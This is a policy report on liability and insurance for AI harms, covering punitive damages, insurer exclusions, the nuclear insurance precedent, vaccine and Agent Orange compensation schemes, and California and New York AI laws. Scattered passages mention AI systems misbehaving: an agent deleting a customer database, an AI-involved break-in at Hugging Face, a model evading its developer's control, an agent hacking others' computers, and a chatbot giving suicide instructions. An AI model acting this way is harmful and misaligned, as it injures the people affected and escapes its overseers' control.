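Suppose four conditions contributed to a $100 million harm and M is small enough to ignore. If F is about 3.2, the damages are $10 billion, the amount Weil's formula gives for the sceptic's estimate. If F is 10, they are $1 trillion, the amount it gives for the pessimist's. The experts would still disagree, but legislators would settle the question once, in advance, when they chose F. The jury would only have to count conditions, and a developer whose system met none of them would pay only the ordinary damages plus M.

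Counting the conditions could be hard, because experts who disagree about whether an AI system has values at all are unlikely to agree on whether those values changed greatly. With F at 10, each disputed condition changes the damages tenfold, so one finding about whether a model deceived someone intentionally could change the damages by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some of the conditions have also become common since 2023. A commercial agent that mistakenly deletes a customer's database would probably meet at least two of them, because it acts as an agent and does a wide range of tasks. The customer's damages would then be about ten times the loss if F is 3.2, and a hundred times the loss if F is 10. Legislators would need to revise the list of conditions, and due process would limit these awards as it limits Weil's.

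Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI will cause human extinction, disagrees with Hanson about that risk but wrote that he could see Hanson's rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide. In 2024 Hanson added that most of the extra money should go to a wider group than the victims.

### How insurers treat a risk they cannot measure

Both Weil and Hanson would also make developers buy liability insurance, but insurers do not like risks whose probability nobody knows.

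Suppose three insurers consider a policy that pays $100 million if a certain accident happens. They estimate its chance at 0.5%, 1% and 3% a year, so they need premiums of at least $500,000, $1 million and $3 million. The customer chooses the cheapest. If the true chance is 1%, the insurer that wins the business loses $500,000 a year on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout cites research that found insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves from the winner's curse. Disagreement among experts can therefore raise the price of insurance even if their average estimate stays the same.

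Losses that happen together are a separate problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than twenty. If all the customers depend on the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has, on average, no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance.

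EconoFact reports that insurers also lack reliable records of AI incidents and fear that the costs could be extremely high.

### AI exclusions and new policies

For years most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered an accident caused by AI if they would have covered the same accident with another cause. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are still covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

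In late 2025 some insurers began to withdraw from AI coverage. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit what they would pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box".

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that covers any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of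 AI "by any person or entity". Such broad wording may backfire. If a definition of AI includes predictive text and long-standing medical software, a policyholder can argue that it is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer.

Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance broking business, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on such exclusions.

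Other companies now sell policies specifically for AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three of them. Munich Re offers performance guarantees for AI models, Armilla launched a policy in 2025 that requires ongoing checks of model quality, and Testudo began covering lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026. Cowbell plans to cover small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027 when their AI agents act beyond their authority or without the required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

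These policies are far too small for a frontier developer's worst risks. Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models is $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In 2024 Weil put the upper limit for existing insurance policies of any kind at around $10 billion. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

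Estimates of how much insurance developers would need are weakly supported. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. The company sells AI insurance, so it has a financial interest in the estimate.

### Compulsory insurance

Requiring a developer to hold more insurance than anyone would sell would amount to a ban. A LessWrong reply to Hanson, also called *foom liability*, describes this as a first impression of the idea, but ultimately prefers the idea to a pause in AI research and suggests making the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. A requirement might also create some of the missing supply, because insurers would know that every developer had to buy.

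A compulsory policy only partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If the limit is $10 billion, the insurer has no direct reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. It would still try to make such disasters less likely, which may matter more than limiting their size.

Insurance can also make a company more careless, since someone else pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for research. Others have set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurers to be most useful for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, because companies already lose sales when they harm their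 own customers.

Trout therefore recommends a narrow insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic AI risks and encourages developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it did not fund the research.

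### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry has a scheme rather like the one Trout recommends, and it could be set up without first agreeing on the probability of a meltdown. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities did not want to build reactors without limits on their liability and insurers had no record of accidents to work from. Insurers pooled the roughly $60 million they were willing to risk, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped total liability at the sum.

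The industry has since replaced most of the government's share. Each operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceeded that amount, every operator in the country would contribute, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and costs.

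Each nuclear operator may have to pay for another's accident, so operators have good reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. Trout says that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. He also says that the nuclear insurers' engineers regularly inspect plants and model how accidents would happen, because accidents are too rare for ordinary statistics.

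Trout proposes that AI developers face the same combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and a cap on liability. He would also make the developer the only party that victims could sue, to reduce litigation and keep premiums down. A company's assets already limit what victims can collect, so victims are better off under a legal cap if it is higher than those assets and insurance covers the difference.

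He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful and thinks it would mainly reduce how much they do. That reduction would be part of the purpose for Weil, who wants developers to wait if they cannot make a system safe.

Nuclear power is an imperfect model for AI. The cost of a nuclear accident can be spread across more than ninety American reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. These developers also compete with one another and keep their methods secret, whereas utilities had little reason to hide safety improvements from each other. A cap on liability may also be politically difficult. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in September 2026 that the government should not give AI laboratories a liability exemption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

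### Fees and bonds

Trout notes that the early nuclear scheme based each plant's fee for the government's share of the coverage on the plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce the fee by being more careful. For AI risks that no insurer can cover, he proposes a government programme that would charge developers for each large training run, with fees that reflect the danger, and compensate the victims of a disaster. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee would be due even if no smaller accident ever happened.

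A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probability. Trout would pay respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and earns more if their answer is more common than people predicted. Under certain conditions, honesty is the best strategy for experts who expect most others to be honest. The programme could ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee.

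The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but they can still disagree. If half of them say 0.01% and half say 1%, the government has to choose how to combine the answers, and the fee depends on that choice. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He also notes that the government could not pay damages for human extinction either, so in that case the fee would serve only as a deterrent.

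In 1990, Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a bond whose size would not depend on the probability of disaster. A company starting an environmentally risky project would deposit an amount equal to the worst damage the project might plausibly cause. It would get the money back as it showed that the damage had not occurred or would be smaller than feared. The company would therefore have a reason to pay for research that reduced the uncertainty.

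The table applies these ideas to the $1 trillion disaster. It assumes that there is one training run a year, that the experts' estimates are annual, and that money borrowed for a bond costs 4 percentage points more in interest than the bond earns.

| Payment in advance | Yearly cost if the chance is 0.01% | Yearly cost if the chance is 1% | Whose estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's government fee | $100 million | $10 billion | The surveyed experts', once the government combines them |
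| Insurance with a $10 billion limit | $1 million, plus a charge for uncertainty | $100 million, plus a charge for uncertainty | The insurer's |
| Bond for the full $1 trillion | $40 billion | $40 billion | Whoever decides what the worst plausible loss is |

No AI developer could deposit $1 trillion. A $10 billion bond would still cost $400 million a year, four times the basic cost of insuring the same sum on the pessimist's estimate. Jason Shogren and colleagues similarly objected in 1993 that companies may not have the cash for environmental bonds. A bond makes more sense for a small, well-defined risk, or where no insurer will offer cover at a reasonable price.

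It is also unclear when an AI developer should get its bond back. A mining company can show an inspector that it has restored the land, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies, and years without a disaster would provide little evidence about a risk of 0.01% a year. Someone would have to decide how much expert agreement is enough to release the bond, and the developer would keep paying for the bond until experts reached that level of agreement.

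## Official lists, certification and compensation schemes

A legislature can choose in advance who will settle questions that experts disagree about. It can let an official keep a list of injuries that qualify for compensation, or let an inspector certify that a company has taken adequate precautions. The result of a claim then depends on the list or the certificate, even if experts still disagree. One decision can avoid thousands of trials over the same scientific question, but if it is wrong, all of those cases will be decided wrongly.

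### The Vaccine Injury Table

In the early 1980s, American families sued the makers of whooping-cough vaccine over seizures and brain damage in children. Experts disagreed about whether the vaccine could cause lasting brain damage, and several makers stopped selling it. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which requires anyone who blames a covered vaccine for an injury to claim from a federal fund before suing the maker. Judicial officers of the US Court of Federal Claims, called special masters, decide the claims without a jury. Claimants do not have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

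The Act created a Vaccine Injury Table, which pairs vaccines with conditions and sets a time limit for the first symptoms. The table now pairs flu vaccine with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, if symptoms begin between 3 and 42 days after the injection. A claimant who matches an entry needs no expert on causation, because the law presumes that the vaccine was responsible unless the government proves that something else probably was.

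The Secretary of Health and Human Services can revise the Table by regulation, after public comment and advice from a commission of health professionals, lawyers and members of the public. The Secretary doesn't need a fixed level of scientific agreement to do this, and officials add conditions for policy reasons as well as scientific ones. In 1995 the Secretary removed one kind of seizure disorder from the Table and narrowed its definition of brain injury after whooping-cough vaccine, so many later claimants had to prove causation themselves.

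The US vaccine injury compensation fund gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Makers of safe and risky vaccines pay the same rate, so the tax gives them no reason to make a vaccine safer. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act also bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. Regulators therefore have to provide most of the pressure to improve safety that liability would otherwise create.

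The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the scheme, publishes monthly figures. Its *Data & Statistics* (2026) counts 26,670 claims decided from 1988 to August 2026, of which 13,310 succeeded, at a cost of about $5.6 billion. Of the decided claims filed from 2006 to 2024, 74% succeeded. For the same period, the summary gives a rate of roughly one compensated person per million doses, but the totals beneath it give nearly two. Flu vaccine accounts for three-quarters of the compensated claims.

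Most successful claimants receive money without any official finding that a vaccine injured them. About 59% of the successful claims from that period ended in settlements, the government conceded 36%, and a special master or judge decided only 5%. From June 2024 to November 2025, about 85% of decided claims succeeded, and the government had not conceded most of those (Pearlman, 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). A high success rate is therefore poor evidence of how often vaccines cause harm. Claims still take two to three years on average.

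### Claims outside the Table

Someone whose condition is not on the Table can still claim but must prove causation. Margaret Althen had tetanus and hepatitis A injections in March 1997. Within weeks she had lost the sight in her right eye, and doctors later diagnosed an inflammatory disease of the central nervous system. A neurologist testified that the tetanus vaccine was responsible, but the special master rejected her claim because she had no peer-reviewed literature suggesting a link.

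The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these claims, ruled for her in *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005). The Act accepts medical opinion as proof, so special masters may not insist on published research. A claimant has to provide three things, each more likely than not:

- a medical theory connecting the vaccine with the injury
- a logical sequence of cause and effect showing that the vaccine was the reason for it
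- a suitable interval between the two

Neither timing nor ruling out other causes is enough on its own to prove causation. But the judges thought Congress meant "close calls" to be decided in favour of injured people, and they upheld an award even though the causal link had not been medically established.

Under *Althen*, a claimant can win without expert consensus but can still lose if the science is weak. In *Gamboa-Avila v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*, decided in February 2026, a man blamed a pneumococcal vaccine for his Guillain-Barré syndrome. His expert argued that parts of the vaccine resemble molecules in the covering of the nerves, so the immune system attacks both. A similar theory about flu vaccine had become widely accepted, and the government had added Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination to the Table in 2017. The special master noted that no study supported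 the theory for the pneumococcal vaccine, and that the bacterium it protects against does not cause the syndrome. The Federal Circuit held that the special master could count the lack of literature as one weakness among several.

In the same case, the special master acknowledged that he was alone in rejecting the theory, which other special masters had accepted on identical evidence. The appeals court called it arbitrary and unfair for a claimant's success to depend on who hears the case, and suggested sending related claims to the same special master.

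The scheme had avoided this problem when more than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Special masters collected the scientific evidence in one proceeding and heard six test cases, all of which failed. In *Hazlehurst v. Secretary, Department of Health & Human Services* (2009), the Court of Federal Claims upheld one of those decisions. The lenient standard in *Althen* did not require compensation for claims based on a theory that large studies had contradicted.

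A separate scheme covers COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency countermeasures. Claimants must provide what the regulations call "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence", and they cannot appeal to a court. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records 8,004 decisions by June 2026. Only 149 claimants were found eligible, and 90 had received money. Some of the 7,855 refusals were for missing medical records, so the evidence standard does not explain all of the difference between the two schemes. Both schemes protect manufacturers from most lawsuits, but a person injured by a COVID-19 vaccine is much less likely to receive anything in exchange.

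### Agent Orange

Between 1962 and 1971, American forces sprayed Agent Orange and other herbicides over Vietnam. Some of the chemicals contained dioxin, which is highly toxic, and veterans later blamed them for cancers and other diseases. Veterans who sued the manufacturers settled for $180 million in 1984. Judge Jack Weinstein, who thought the evidence of causation was very weak, dismissed the claims of those who refused to join the settlement.

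The Agent Orange Act of 1991 gave veterans another route to compensation. To receive disability payments, a veteran has to show a service connection, meaning that military service caused or worsened the condition. The Act used presumptions to ease the two hardest parts of that proof. It presumed that anyone who had served in Vietnam during the war had been exposed, because few records showed where individual troops had been during the spraying. It also required the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to presume a service connection for any disease with a "positive association" with the herbicides, meaning that the credible evidence for the association at least equalled the credible evidence against it.

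The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the research about every two years and sorted diseases into categories, from sufficient evidence of an association to evidence suggesting none. The Secretary then had 60 days to decide whether to add a disease. Federal taxpayers paid the benefits.

The Agent Orange test is easier to meet than the vaccine test in two respects. First, evenly balanced evidence is enough, whereas a vaccine claimant must show that causation is more likely than not. In *White v. HHS* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected a man's argument that he should win his vaccine case because the evidence was evenly balanced. Second, the Agent Orange test concerns an association in a population, so a veteran does not have to show that herbicide caused his own illness. If exposure raised the rate of a disease by 20%, it would account for only one in six cases among exposed veterans,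 but the government would pay all six.

Compensating people on limited evidence can be expensive. The Academy found limited evidence of an association with type 2 diabetes in 2000, and the Secretary added the disease to the list the next year. By 2010 about 270,000 Vietnam veterans were receiving compensation for it, according to the Associated Press, and many of them would have developed it anyway as they aged. When the department added heart disease and two other conditions in 2010, it expected to pay about $42 billion over ten years.

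The decision-maker can also be too slow. The Academy rated the evidence on high blood pressure as limited in its 2006 review and as sufficient in 2018, but the department did not add the condition. Congress added it in the PACT Act of 2022, when many of the veterans were already in their seventies. High blood pressure is extremely common, and the department that had to judge the evidence also had to fund the compensation. The 1991 procedure had expired in 2015, and the PACT Act introduced a new one for toxic exposures in general.

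| Route | Who decides whether the product can cause the harm | Evidence needed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Injury Table | The health secretary, by regulation | No fixed level | A tax on vaccines |
| Vaccine claim outside the Table | A special master | More likely than not; no published literature needed | A tax on vaccines |
| Agent Orange Act, 1991 | The veterans' secretary, after the Academy's review | Evidence for an association at least equal to the evidence against | Taxpayers |
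| COVID-19 vaccine scheme | Federal health officials | Compelling and reliable scientific evidence | Taxpayers |

### How a safe harbour works

Unlike a compensation list, which helps claimants, a safe harbour shields a company that met a stated standard or held a stated certificate, so a court does not have to ask whether the company should have done more. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against claims that their poor computer security caused a data breach if they follow a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

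A legal defence for certified companies is attractive when experts disagree, because the companies know beforehand what they have to do. But it can discourage further precautions if the standard proves wrong. Suppose a certified AI developer still has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. It then learns of a new $2 million safeguard that would halve the risk but is not required by the certificate. The safeguard would reduce society's expected loss by $5 million. A developer that expects to pay for the loss will install it, but one with complete immunity has no financial reason to.

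Under a rebuttable presumption of care, the court assumes that a certified developer was careful until the claimant produces evidence to the contrary. If claimants had a 30% chance of overcoming the presumption, the safeguard would save the developer only $1.5 million in expected liability, and the developer would not install it. The developer would install it only if that chance exceeded 40%. A presumption can therefore preserve most of the incentive to improve or very little of it, depending on how hard it is to rebut.

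Some American laws go further and let a regulator's approval block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device, and the Supreme Court held that federal law barred his claims about its design and label. The Court used similar reasoning about the Roundup label in *Durnell*. Neither man had a special fund to claim from, as a child with a vaccine injury does.

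Certifiers can also miss a danger that a standard does cover. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's quality system for years without discovering the fraud. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although it had to act on evidence of a problem. PIP's certificate did not protect it from lawsuits. If the certificate had been a complete defence, with no exception for fraud, PIP would have benefited from deceiving its inspector.

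### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 began as a strong safe harbour for AI. Under the March 2025 version, the state's Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave an example of how certification under the bill could prevent lawsuits. A company might buy a certified system for its self-driving cars, notice serious safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also feared that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards, and that nobody could anticipate every risk of a complex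 AI system when certifying it.

Fathom, the AI policy group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. It estimated that only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise, and the bill would have required the Attorney General to designate at least one. People who know how to test AI models may reasonably want a law that uses their skills, so this doesn't prove bad motives. But Fathom would have gained business from a certificate whose main attraction was immunity.

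Opposition came from both sides. The Consumer Attorneys of California said that companies could already tell a court they had met a good standard, and that a bad standard should not take away anyone's right to sue. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represent businesses, objected despite the prospect of immunity, citing vague criteria and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

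The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption of care that protected only developers, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026 the bill had a state commission choosing the verifiers, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) indicate that the presumption was removed at the same stage. Later amendments removed the commission too.

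| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit on an injury claim |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence for a certified system, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a claimant can rebut |
| January 2026 | No presumption |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

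The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, but developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law does not make a company liable solely for failing to follow one of these standards.

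The safe harbour was removed, but California's framework still gives defendants a little help. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that an audit may mitigate liability, though it notes that the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear. This probably changes little, because courts already consider compliance with safety standards in negligence cases. The main benefit to a developer may be that a judge would find it hard to exclude a proper audit as irrelevant. A claimant can still argue that the standard was too weak, or that the audit did not examine the fault that caused the injury.

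### Who may audit, and who pays them

AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day, regulates the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law requires a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, it bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to open the registry during 2027 instead, and to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May of that year.

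Under AB 1405, auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job in which a financial interest would likely impair their judgment. Their reports must describe any deficiencies, how to correct them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep the reports for ten years.

Like a developer's own test results, these reports could help either side in a lawsuit. SB 813 makes hiring a verification organisation voluntary, so a developer that expects bad findings can avoid creating that evidence. A complete safe harbour would have given developers a much stronger reason to ask for an audit, but it would have left victims without a claim. The final law lets victims keep their claims and offers developers less protection.

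Verifiers may find it difficult to stay independent even with good rules. SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay the verifier as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the verifier may still hope to be hired again. METR's investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. OpenAI's help shows how much an outside investigator may need from the company it is investigating, though it does not mean that METR's findings were wrong.

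The Business Software Alliance opposed the two laws because national and international standards were still developing, but OpenAI supported both. Newsom has also asked for advice, due by 16 November 2026, on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and on a "kill switch" for their models.

### What the transparency laws add

Other state laws create duties for frontier developers without certifying anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The fullest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

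SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A developer must explain how it assesses these risks, but the law sets no probability above which it must stop. Each company can therefore follow its own experts, as long as it publishes its approach.

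Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a company can incur by breaking its own published framework. An injured person cannot sue for the breach itself, but could cite it as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. California law sometimes presumes negligence when a defendant broke a law designed to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. Courts would have to decide whether this rule covers a missing report. The claimant would also have to show that the breach led to the injury, which is easier for an omitted safeguard than for a late form.

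Complying with SB 53 gives a developer no immunity, because the law leaves the developer's other legal duties in place. However, the prospect of lawsuits may encourage companies to promise less in their frameworks, since a modest framework is easier to follow than an ambitious one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach as California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the Act gives victims no new right to sue.

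These thresholds determine what companies must plan for and report. They do not limit compensation, so the family of one person killed by an AI system can still bring an ordinary claim.

### Federal bills on liability and state law

Congress could override these choices. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system and makes a mistake. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep current technical information about the model and its limits. It would lose the protection for reckless or deliberate misconduct.

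The bill relies on disclosure rather than on proof that the system is safe. This makes some sense if a doctor can use the information to spot a wrong diagnosis, but less if nobody outside the company could detect the fault. In that case the doctor might have behaved reasonably, and the patient might recover nothing from anyone. The bill would not protect a developer whose agent broke into a stranger's computers, because no professional was using the agent on a client's behalf.

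A rival bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would create federal products liability for AI systems and let states keep stronger protections. Neither bill has become law.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to propose legislation that would displace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute or abolish negligence claims, but Congress can do both. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court treated an ordinary negligence claim as a state "requirement". A federal law that barred states from imposing requirements on AI models could therefore block lawsuits as well as regulations, unless Congress expressly preserved the lawsuits.

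Displacing state law also differs from what Congress did for nuclear power, where it limited liability but required insurance. If Congress barred claims against AI developers without creating a fund or a demanding safety standard, it would in effect give them a safe harbour they had done nothing to earn.

### What happens when the decision is wrong

In the chemical example from the discussion of causation, each patient loses $300,000. If the chemical is harmful, it causes 100 of 300 cases. If it is harmless, there are only 200 cases, all with other causes.

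| Design | If the chemical is harmful | If the chemical is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is on a list, with full compensation | Patients receive $90 million, of which $60 million goes to people it did not harm | Patients receive $60 million for harm it did not cause |
| The disease is on a list, with a fixed $100,000 each | Patients receive $30 million, but each victim gets a third of their loss | Patients receive $20 million for harm it did not cause |
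| Each patient must prove causation by statistics | Patients receive nothing, and victims bear $30 million of losses | Patients receive nothing, correctly |
| The maker has a complete safe harbour | Patients receive nothing, and victims bear $30 million of losses | Patients receive nothing, correctly |

The last two rows look alike only because these patients have no evidence beyond statistics. A patient with strong evidence about their own case, such as a chat log, could win under the ordinary rule but not against a complete safe harbour.

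Listing the disease with full compensation pays $60 million to people whose disease the chemical did not cause, whether or not the chemical is harmful. If the evidence is evenly balanced, which was enough for listing under the Agent Orange Act, refusing to list the disease leaves an average of $15 million of losses uncompensated. A legislature should therefore list it only if it considers a dollar of uncompensated harm at least four times as bad as a dollar paid by mistake. That may be a fair judgment about soldiers whom the government sent into sprayed areas without keeping proper records. It is harder to defend when the money comes from a private company that had no such responsibility for the claimants.

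Interested parties also have reason to influence whoever controls the list or certificate. An industry may press for weak standards, claimants may press for more entries, and a department that has to pay may delay. Political appointees can also have strong scientific opinions of their own. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes an October 2026 programme led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine sceptic. It includes a new clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. These measures do not themselves change the Vaccine Injury Table, and better monitoring could reveal real injuries. But Kennedy also has the power to propose additions to the Table that most specialists would reject.

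Separating the jobs reduces this danger. Under the Agent Orange Act, an outside scientific body published its assessment before the Secretary decided, so everyone could see when the decision differed from the assessment. California could likewise require verifiers to publish their tests and let independent researchers look for what the tests miss. Both arrangements make bad decisions easier to challenge, though they don't prevent them.

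For AI, a list would work best for injuries that happen often and leave a record. It might cover a teenager who attempts suicide soon after a chatbot gave instructions for it, and a levy on chatbot companies could fund the awards. An official would still have to decide how much time could pass between the instructions and the attempt, and a levy that ignored each company's safety record would do little to prevent further cases. A list would have no entry for AI behaviour that nobody had seen before, so its first victims would need a route like the one Althen used, in which a plausible explanation from a qualified expert can be enough before anyone has published a study.
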